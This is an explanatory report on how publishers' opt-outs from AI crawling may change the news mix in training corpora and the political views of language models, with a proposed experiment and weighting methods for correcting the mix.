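In *The Neutral Mask*, Tam (2026) compared Llama 3.1 8B, another of Meta's open models, before and after further training. Before the further training, the model wrote in a partisan voice that depended on the prompt. It continued a sentence about the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, as if it were the foundation, and continued one about the American Civil Liberties Union in that group's voice. Afterwards, it described both organisations from the outside and listed arguments for and against contested policies.

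Tam also examined the model's internal activity along a direction that separates Republican from Democratic text, which an earlier study had found using 190,491 tweets by members of Congress. Across 84 prompts, later training shrank the range of scores along this direction to less than a quarter of what it had been. The direction remained, though, and pushing the model's activity along it could bring partisan text back. Tam cautions that the scores from before later training don't reliably measure partisanship, because the earlier study found the direction in the finished model. The change in the written answers is easier to interpret. On this evidence, later training hides much of what the model learned from the web but doesn't delete it.

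Ceron and colleagues found more continuity in OLMo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, whose stances leaned the same way at every stage of training. Political documents made up about 2.5% of the later training data, compared with 5.4% of the web data, but they were more lopsided. In the data used to train the model to follow instructions, left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones by more than six to one, compared with about two to one in the web data. Later training seems to have strengthened the model's existing lean.

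Both findings can be true because the researchers asked different kinds of question. Ceron and colleagues had models agree or disagree with a statement, while Tam had the model complete a sentence freely. Tam points out that a model that must agree or disagree can't answer that there are arguments on both sides. A test that used only one format could miss a real shift or show an apparent one caused by the format.

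Developers' choices also affect what a model says. *PoliticsBench* (2026) placed eight models on a scale from −100 (most conservative) to +100 (most liberal). Seven scored between 19 and 39, while xAI's Grok averaged −7.8, too close to zero to count as a definite lean. All large developers draw on much the same web, so the difference probably has more to do with how xAI handled its data and later training than with which newspapers block crawlers. The benchmark tested only finished models, so it can't separate these causes.

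Yet the effect of scripted news in Waight and colleagues' experiment survived later training. They also found a matching pattern in commercial models. Across 37 countries with a language spoken mostly within their borders, where the press was less free, models answered questions about the country's politics more favourably to its government in the local language than in English. An update in Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of US based LLMs* shows the same pattern for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 across 38 countries. These audits are correlational, but they make it unlikely that the influence of sources is limited to small or old models.

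The effect may even grow with model size. In Waight and colleagues' audit, GPT-3.5 gave the more pro-government answer in Chinese 72.6% of the time, and the larger GPT-4o did so 84.0% of the time. *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models* (2025) found that larger models lean more strongly towards the libertarian left than smaller ones. But Elbouanani and colleagues' larger model shifted less than their smaller one. Given this mixed evidence, a shift measured in a small model could overestimate or underestimate the shift in a frontier model.

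### Two predictions about missing news

One possibility is that losing mainstream news weakens the influence of prevailing opinion on a model on every topic. A model learns which positions are ordinary partly from how often they appear in its training text. If the outlets that report those positions withdraw and partisan sites stay, the model's estimate of ordinary opinion should become less accurate, on old questions such as the death penalty as well as on new ones. Models trained on text from before August 2023 would be closest to prevailing opinion, and each later generation would be further from it.

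The other possibility is that older crawls, encyclopedias and institutional sources such as universities and courts preserve the missing text's influence on a model's answers. Developers can still train every new model on articles collected before the blocks. In that case, a model from 2026 would answer the death penalty question much as a model from 2023 did. Its answers would shift only on events since the blocks, which the old articles don't cover.

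A small calculation shows how far apart the predictions are. Take the earlier invented news mix, in which neutral outlets fell from 60% of the text to about 42% once blocks took effect. Suppose a developer trains on equal amounts of news from the ten years before the blocks and the three years since:

neutral share = (10 × 60% + 3 × 42%) ÷ 13 = 56%

On a question that has been in the news throughout, 56% of the model's training text is neutral, only four points less than before the blocks. On an event from last year, the share is 42%. Old articles keep the neutral share higher on old questions, but their effect shrinks each year. Ten years after the blocks, the share on those questions will be 51%. It will fall to that level sooner if a developer favours recent text. A developer who deletes opted-out text retrospectively, as the builders of Apertus did, loses much of the old articles' effect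 at once.

For long-standing questions, the current evidence fits the prediction of preservation better than that of general drift. Removing 1,158 news publishers barely changed what Fan and colleagues' models knew, and corpora built by different groups in different ways lean in the same direction. The case for general drift rests mainly on experiments with concentrated slanted text. But nobody has measured models' views in the situation the two predictions describe.

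Comparing an old model with a new one can't show whether missing text changed the model's answers. Developers also change post-training, model size and data sources between releases, and any of these could change the answers. The old model's training data also contains nothing about later events, so there are no earlier answers about them to compare. To see whether missing news shifted a model's answers about the 2024 US election, researchers need a second model trained on data from the same period with the news included.

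### A test that would tell them apart

The test needs at least four corpora of equal size, all drawn from the full FineWeb, because FineWeb-Edu's filter discards much political writing:

| Corpus | Opted-out news from before August 2023 | Opted-out news since then |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | Kept | Included |
| Recent news missing | Kept | Left out |
| All opted-out news missing | Left out | Left out |
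| Control | Kept | Included, with an equal amount of other news left out at random |

The second corpus simulates a developer who reuses old crawls and obeys current blocks, and the third simulates one who also removes older text. The control separates the effect of losing these particular outlets from the effect of losing news in general. In each case, the researchers would replace the missing text with more text from the rest of the corpus, as would happen in an ordinary training run.

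The hardest part is obtaining the recent articles for the complete corpus, since the crawlers never collected them. Researchers could license them from publishers. A cheaper approach is to simulate blocking by removing some of the mainstream outlets that stayed open, at the blocking rates the surveys found. This works only if the open outlets resemble the closed ones. Researchers would have to check that by comparing older articles from both groups.

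Each corpus needs several training runs with different random starts. Suppose that a model's score on a 100-point opinion scale varies from run to run with a standard deviation of one point. With *n* runs per corpus, the standard error of the difference between two corpora's average scores is √(2 ÷ *n*). A study could reliably detect only a difference of about four points with one run per corpus, or about two points with five. Nobody knows the real variation yet, so a study should first train several models on the complete corpus to measure it.

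A university group could carry out twenty runs. Training a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens takes about 9 × 10²⁰ calculations, or about 600 hours on a single Nvidia H100 chip. The test should also include an 8-billion-parameter model, which would take about five times as long, because the smaller one may have learned too little about politics to give stable answers. Partly training one shared model, then finishing copies of it on different text, would take less computation, but it would put all the differences at the end of training and probably overstate their effect.

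The questions should cover long-standing political and moral issues, events from before August 2023, and events since. The earlier and later events should be similar in kind, for example a Supreme Court ruling from 2022 and one from 2024. Each opinion question also needs a factual question on the same topic, to distinguish a change in the model's opinion of an event from a lack of information about it. The models should answer without web search, which could supply the missing articles.

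Scoring answers only from left to right could miss a change in partisanship. Hyperpartisan sites on both sides have mostly stayed open to crawlers, so a model could become more partisan in both directions while its average score stayed the same. A second score should measure how far the model's answers are from the spread of opinion in public surveys, which are the closest available measure of prevailing opinion.

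The researchers would test every model twice, before and after post-training, which would be identical for all models. Models follow instructions poorly before post-training, so it is better to give them unfinished sentences and compare the probabilities they assign to different endings. After post-training, the researchers can use both agree-or-disagree statements and open questions, with judges who don't know which corpus each model was trained on.

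The two predictions then differ in what they expect relative to the models trained on the complete corpus:

| What the researchers compare | If the pull of prevailing opinion weakens generally | If older and institutional sources preserve it |
|---|---|---|
| Recent news missing, long-standing issues | Views shift | Little or no shift |
| Recent news missing, events before August 2023 | Views shift | Little or no shift |
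| Recent news missing, events since | Views shift | Views shift |
| All opted-out news missing, long-standing issues | Views shift further | Depends on which sources do the preserving |

Both predictions include a shift on recent events, so a study limited to current politics couldn't distinguish between them. The last row shows which sources preserve a model's views on long-standing issues. If those views hold steady even without the older news, then encyclopedias, institutions and reprints are enough to preserve them. If they shift, the old newspaper articles were preserving them, and developers who remove those articles would see a change that other developers would not.

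If the models differ before later training but give the same answers after it, most users wouldn't notice any effect. Tam's results suggest that the difference could still reappear when a user's prompts lead the model to answer in a partisan voice, so the final round should include prompts that state the user's politics. If the models don't differ even before later training, and the test had enough runs to detect a two-point shift, then opt-outs on the scale tested have at most a small effect on the views measured.

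## Correcting a corpus for missing publishers

A developer who suspects that opt-outs have skewed a corpus can try to correct the mix without proof that the skew changes a model's answers. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti propose measuring which sites allow crawling and adjusting how often the developer samples the remaining text. They offer no formula or test, but pollsters have long used a similar method. If young people answer a survey half as often as old people, pollsters count each young person's answer twice.

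### Weighting by blocking rates

Each group of sites gets a weight that makes up for the part that left:

weight = 1 ÷ (1 − blocking rate)

Here are the weights for the three kinds of rated outlet, applied to the earlier invented news mix:

| Group | Blocking rate | Weight | Words left, of every 100 in the old corpus | Words after weighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 58.0% | 2.38 | 25.2 | 60 |
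| Left-leaning | 19.6% | 1.24 | 16.1 | 20 |
| Right-leaning | 4.1% | 1.04 | 19.2 | 20 |

The original 60:20:20 mix returns only because the example removes and restores text at the same rate. If the blocking outlets had supplied 80% of neutral text, 12 words would remain instead of 25. A weight of 2.38 would raise that to 29, making neutral news 42% of the mix. The correct weight would be 5, which a developer can find only by measuring the share of tokens blocked.

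Weighting can restore the total number of articles without restoring the mix of topics. The biggest outlets block crawlers most often, so the neutral outlets that stay open are likely to be smaller and more local. Suppose neutral outlets used to publish 100 articles on foreign affairs and 100 on local government, and the outlets that now block crawlers wrote 90 of the foreign articles and 26 of the local ones. Blocking removes 58% of the articles. Weighting the rest to bring the total back to 200 gives the equivalent of 24 foreign articles and 176 local ones.

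The weights also apply only to text that crawlers collected after the blocks. If a developer combines the 100 old words with the 60 new ones and weights them all, neutral news will make up 70% of the corpus, which is ten percentage points too high.

A developer could test the method on older text, because the archive still has both the outlets that later left and those that stayed. The test would take the 2020 portion of FineWeb, delete the outlets that block crawlers now, weight the rest, and compare the result with the original. If the weighted version has less foreign news than the original, the same weights will probably produce too little for 2026.

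### Repeated articles and empty groups

Giving a group a weight above 1 usually means training on the same articles more than once. Sedova, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints*, measured what repetition costs in over 2,000 training runs that mixed a scarce kind of text with plentiful web text. They model the value of *r* passes over the scarce text, counted in passes over fresh text, as:

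value = 1 + *k* × (1 − e^(−(*r* − 1) ÷ *k*))

The constant *k* sets how quickly repeats lose value. With an illustrative *k* of 15, the formula gives:

| Share of a group's text blocked | Weight | Value in fresh passes |
|---|---|---|
| 58% | 2.4 | 2.3 |
| 80% | 5 | 4.5 |
| 95% | 20 | 11.8 |
| 99% | 100 | 16.0 |
| 100% | None exists | 0 |

At a weight of 2.4, repetition does little harm. In the experiments, the best number of passes was as high as 15 to 20. Beyond that, the model began to overfit and got worse at predicting new text of the same kind. Li, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Domain Data Repetition in LLM Pretraining*, found lower limits. Maths text worked best at about five passes, and Wikipedia, code and medical text at fewer, but neither team tested news.

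A developer can also avoid repetition by sampling the other groups less. Sampling neutral news at 1, left-leaning news at 0.52 and right-leaning news at 0.44 produces the same 60:20:20 mix. This discards about 18 of the 60 remaining words, which is probably acceptable because news is a small part of a web corpus.

Repeating the remaining articles or giving them more weight does not add facts found only in the missing ones. If the only newspaper covering a trial has blocked the crawler, giving other newspapers more weight will not recover its reports.

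When every outlet in a group blocks, the formula divides by zero. This is more likely with narrow groups, such as large national newspapers in one country, but these groups also protect best against replacing foreign news with local news. A developer can widen the group until it contains some open text. Sedova and colleagues found that this can work better than heavy repetition. In their test of quality filters, a model trained on roughly the top 10% of pages eventually predicted high-quality text better than one trained repeatedly on the top 1%. However, a wider group of outlets resembles the missing ones less closely.

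### Filtering, substitute text and licences

*CRED-1* (2026) is an open list of 2,672 low-credibility domains, built by merging two existing lists with simple scripts. Anyone, including a university group, could remove those domains from a corpus at almost no cost.

Filtering out unreliable sites restores none of the missing reporting. How much it raises the remaining outlets' share depends on whether that share is measured against news or the whole corpus. If unreliable sites supply a third of the open news, removing them raises every other outlet's share of news by half. If they supply 1% of the whole corpus, removing them raises highly rated outlets' share of all text from 0.26% to 0.263%.

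The new slant comes from whoever wrote the list. Most of *CRED-1* comes from MBFC's ratings, and when its two sources disagree about a domain's category, it uses the less credible category. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (2026) cites research showing that MBFC agrees closely with other expert and crowd ratings of news quality, so eccentric ratings are less of a worry than gaps in the list. Only 193 domains appear in both of *CRED-1*'s sources, so a filter that used just one of them would miss many sites on the other.

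Openly licensed and public-domain text is also free to use and plentiful. The builders of Olmo 3 had 3.69 billion tokens of Wikipedia and Wikibooks text available, about 13 times the drop in text from highly rated outlets between FineWeb's January 2020 and January 2025 crawls. Such text can restore much of the background knowledge that newspapers used to supply, but little of the daily reporting. It also has its own slants. Books old enough to be out of copyright carry the attitudes of their time, and government documents give the government's account of a dispute. A developer who replaced court reporting with the same amount of text from official press releases would have a worse record of events.

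Buying access is the most direct way to recover the missing articles themselves, including recent ones. It favours the large publishers that developers most want and owners willing to sell, and most university groups can't afford it. Even rich developers may not buy articles to correct the mix of publishers in a corpus. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) states that the company does not pursue partnerships solely for access to publicly available data. Its deals may cover the right to display articles, or non-public material such as archives.

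Smaller payments could in principle open the market to more buyers and sellers. Since July 2025, Cloudflare has been testing a system that lets sites charge crawlers for each page. But according to Chowdhury, the company began moving in July 2026 towards paying publishers when their content appears in an answer, because the number of fetches is a poor guide to value. That suits retrieval better than training, since it is hard to tell which answers were influenced by a particular training article.

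### What developers disclose about filtering and weighting

Developers may already be correcting for some of this. Felix Simon, who studies AI and news at the Reuters Institute, told Fast Company Middle East that developers "filter and weigh data" at several stages (*Misinformation sites have an open-door policy for AI scrapers*). He was commenting on a study by Nicolas Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues, and said one would hope that developers could identify untrustworthy sites by the same means as the researchers. Steinacker-Olsztyn told the same outlet that losing reputable news could make models less reliable.

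Simon is right that developers filter their data, but their disclosures give little sign that they filter news by reliability. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* gives hate speech, adult content, spam and sites that aggregate personal information as examples of what the company removes. Its summary for GPT-6 Astra describes text "filtered for quality and safety" without defining quality. Anthropic's training notice mentions removing duplicates but gives no weights for sources. Developers may do more than they publish, so this is weak evidence about their practice. Without fuller disclosure, though, outsiders can't check whether developers have corrected for missing publishers.

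European Union rules should have helped, because the official template for training-data summaries asks large providers to list the top 10% of the domains they scraped, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. The AI Accountability Lab, a research group in Dublin, found 39 summaries by August 2026 and judged that another 20 were missing. Its *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reports that no provider had named the specific websites it crawled. OpenAI's September summary again gives only categories, such as research repositories, legal resources and community sites.

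OpenAI reports taking steps to apply robots.txt rules for GPTBot to public web datasets as well as to its own crawling, and it names Common Crawl as a source. A publisher that blocks GPTBot but not CCBot may therefore still be absent from OpenAI's training data. Honouring refusals more fully also skews the remaining mix further. OpenAI doesn't specify whether it removes articles that Common Crawl collected before a publisher objected.

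*Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on the Allen Institute's model, gives the fullest account of weighting. The team sorted web pages into 24 topics and divided each topic into 20 tiers by quality score. To set the topic weights, they trained many very small models on different mixes, scored them on various tests, and used the results to predict which mix would score best. Pages about science and software gained the most weight. Within each topic, the team repeated the pages with the highest quality scores up to seven times and discarded those with the lowest.

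Weights of 2.4 are ordinary in this process. The final mix contains about 2.4 times as many tokens of scientific papers from one archive as the team had collected, and 4.5 times as many tokens from mathematical web pages. So a developer could easily give neutral news the weight it needs. But no tier reflects a source's reliability or political leaning, even though politics is one of the 24 topics. The quality scorer was trained on examples such as chatbot conversations and plain-language explanations, and a confident false article could closely resemble those.

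Removing duplicates also causes problems for anyone who adds such labels later. When the Olmo team found near-identical pages, they kept the most recently crawled copy. If the original newspaper has since blocked the crawler, that copy may be a reprint on another site. Weighting by web address would then credit the newspaper's article to the other site.

### Which mix counts as correct

Weights based on blocking rates aim to restore the web as it was before the blocks. A developer might instead want the corpus to match what people read, or to contain only reliable sources. Take an invented corpus of open news with four kinds of outlet, where each weight is the target share divided by the current share:

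| Kind of outlet | Current share | Share in 2022 | Share of reading | Weight to match 2022 | Weight to match reading | Weight for reliable sources only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| National newspapers | 15% | 35% | 50% | 2.33 | 3.33 | 2.92 |
| Local newspapers | 25% | 25% | 10% | 1.00 | 0.40 | 1.25 |
| Careful partisan magazines | 25% | 20% | 10% | 0.80 | 0.40 | 1.00 |
| Unreliable sites | 35% | 20% | 30% | 0.57 | 0.86 | 0 |

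The last column keeps the reliable outlets in their 2022 proportions. All three targets increase the weight of national newspapers, but they differ on everything else. Matching what people read cuts the weight of local newspapers by more than half. It also leaves unreliable sites with more weight than matching the 2022 mix does, because those sites are popular in this example.

The 2022 web is the best target for measuring what opt-outs did, because it predates the gap in blocking between balanced and hyperpartisan domains. It is harder to justify as a target for training a useful model, because the weights also restore the misinformation that was on the web in 2022. Among outlets rated low for factual reporting, 3.7% block GPTBot, which gives this group a weight of 1.04.

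A developer who corrected the corpus to match what people want from a model might reduce news instead of restoring it. Longpre and colleagues compared C4's largest sources with a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT. News sites supplied nearly 40% of the text, but fewer than 1% of the queries seemed to be about news. Users asked for creative writing in more than 30% of conversations. The conversations came from a service on a technical website in 2023 and 2024, so they may not represent users in general, and news articles can also help with questions that aren't about the news.

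The Olmo team in effect chose a different target, the data mix that produces the best scores on a set of tests. They found that the best mix changed depending on whether the tests emphasised maths, code or question answering. If none of the tests depends on recent reporting, this method gives a developer little reason to restore that reporting.

For a general-purpose model, it seems most sensible to weight sources of factual reporting by reliability, and to check separately that the reliable sources include a range of political views. Somebody still has to judge reliability, so the developer should publish the list of sources and their weights.

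### Who should bear the cost

Publishers argue that they pay for the reporting and get too little back. In Digiday's *Reuters and Time adopt bot-blocking whitelists to rein in AI crawlers*, Josh London of Reuters said that access to its content "must be earned". Reuters also pays to serve pages to bots, and a colleague said the savings from blocking them could almost cover the cost of the blocking service. Lindsay Van Kirk of People Inc. said the goal is to make scraping slower and more expensive, which gives AI companies a reason to negotiate. Reuters has licensing agreements with Microsoft and Meta.

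Traffic figures support the complaint. Chowdhury reports Cloudflare's counts of how many pages a company's crawlers fetch for each visitor the company sends to a site. In mid-2026 the figure was about five for Google, in the high hundreds for OpenAI, and below 2,000 for Anthropic, whose figure had been 286,000 in January 2025. Training crawls send no visitors by design, visits from apps often go uncounted, and Cloudflare sells tools to block or charge crawlers. These caveats make the exact ratios doubtful, but they are unlikely to explain a more than hundredfold gap between Google and the other two companies.

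In *Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI*, Zhao and Berman estimate that large publishers' weekly visits fell by about 7% within six weeks of blocking AI crawlers. They found a similar but less precisely estimated fall in a panel that records only human browsing. But Reuters told Digiday that its traffic had not declined after it started blocking bots by default.

Developers want broad access because a model needs examples of many subjects, languages and styles. OpenAI describes broad coverage as an aim of its corpus, and Anthropic argues that models learn general patterns and do not store text like a database. But publishers can lose income even if a model never copies a sentence, because a reader who gets the answer from a chatbot may not visit the publisher's site. The dispute is therefore partly about whether developers owe publishers something for training on pages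 that anyone may read, and better filtering or weighting of the corpus can't settle that question.

Longpre and colleagues warn that indiscriminate blocks also harm archives, academics and non-commercial projects. More than 10,000 research articles reportedly cite Common Crawl, for example. They also expect some small sites, which have few ways to protect themselves, to leave the open web or move behind logins.

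Chowdhury's proposed terms.txt file would let a publisher allow archiving, charge for training and set a separate rule for research. This distributes the burden better than blocking everyone, but a publisher has little reason to admit an archive if AI companies can then take its articles from there. Allowing archiving therefore depends on developers also honouring a publisher's refusal when they use archived text, as OpenAI reports doing for GPTBot.

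Reweighting does not address the publishers' complaint. It costs a developer almost nothing but does not pay publishers, and if it worked well, it would weaken their bargaining position. Licensing pays publishers but leaves university groups without the text. A public body could help both by buying a licence for non-commercial research, although taxpayers would pay for it.

### Judging a claim that a corpus has been corrected

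A developer who claims to have corrected a corpus should be able to answer these questions:

- What mix was the target, and who rated the sources?
- Do the blocking rates count tokens, and do they cover the crawlers and opt-out rules that determined what the corpus contains?
- Did the list of sites exist before the blocks, so that it includes the publishers that left?
- Do the weights apply only to text from after the blocks?
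- What is the largest weight, and how many times does the model train on the same article as a result?
- Which kinds of outlet have no open text left, and what replaced them?
- When the developer tried the weights on older text, did they recover the original topics and regions as well as the original totals?
- Did the correction change a model's answers about events since the blocks, compared with an otherwise identical model trained without it?
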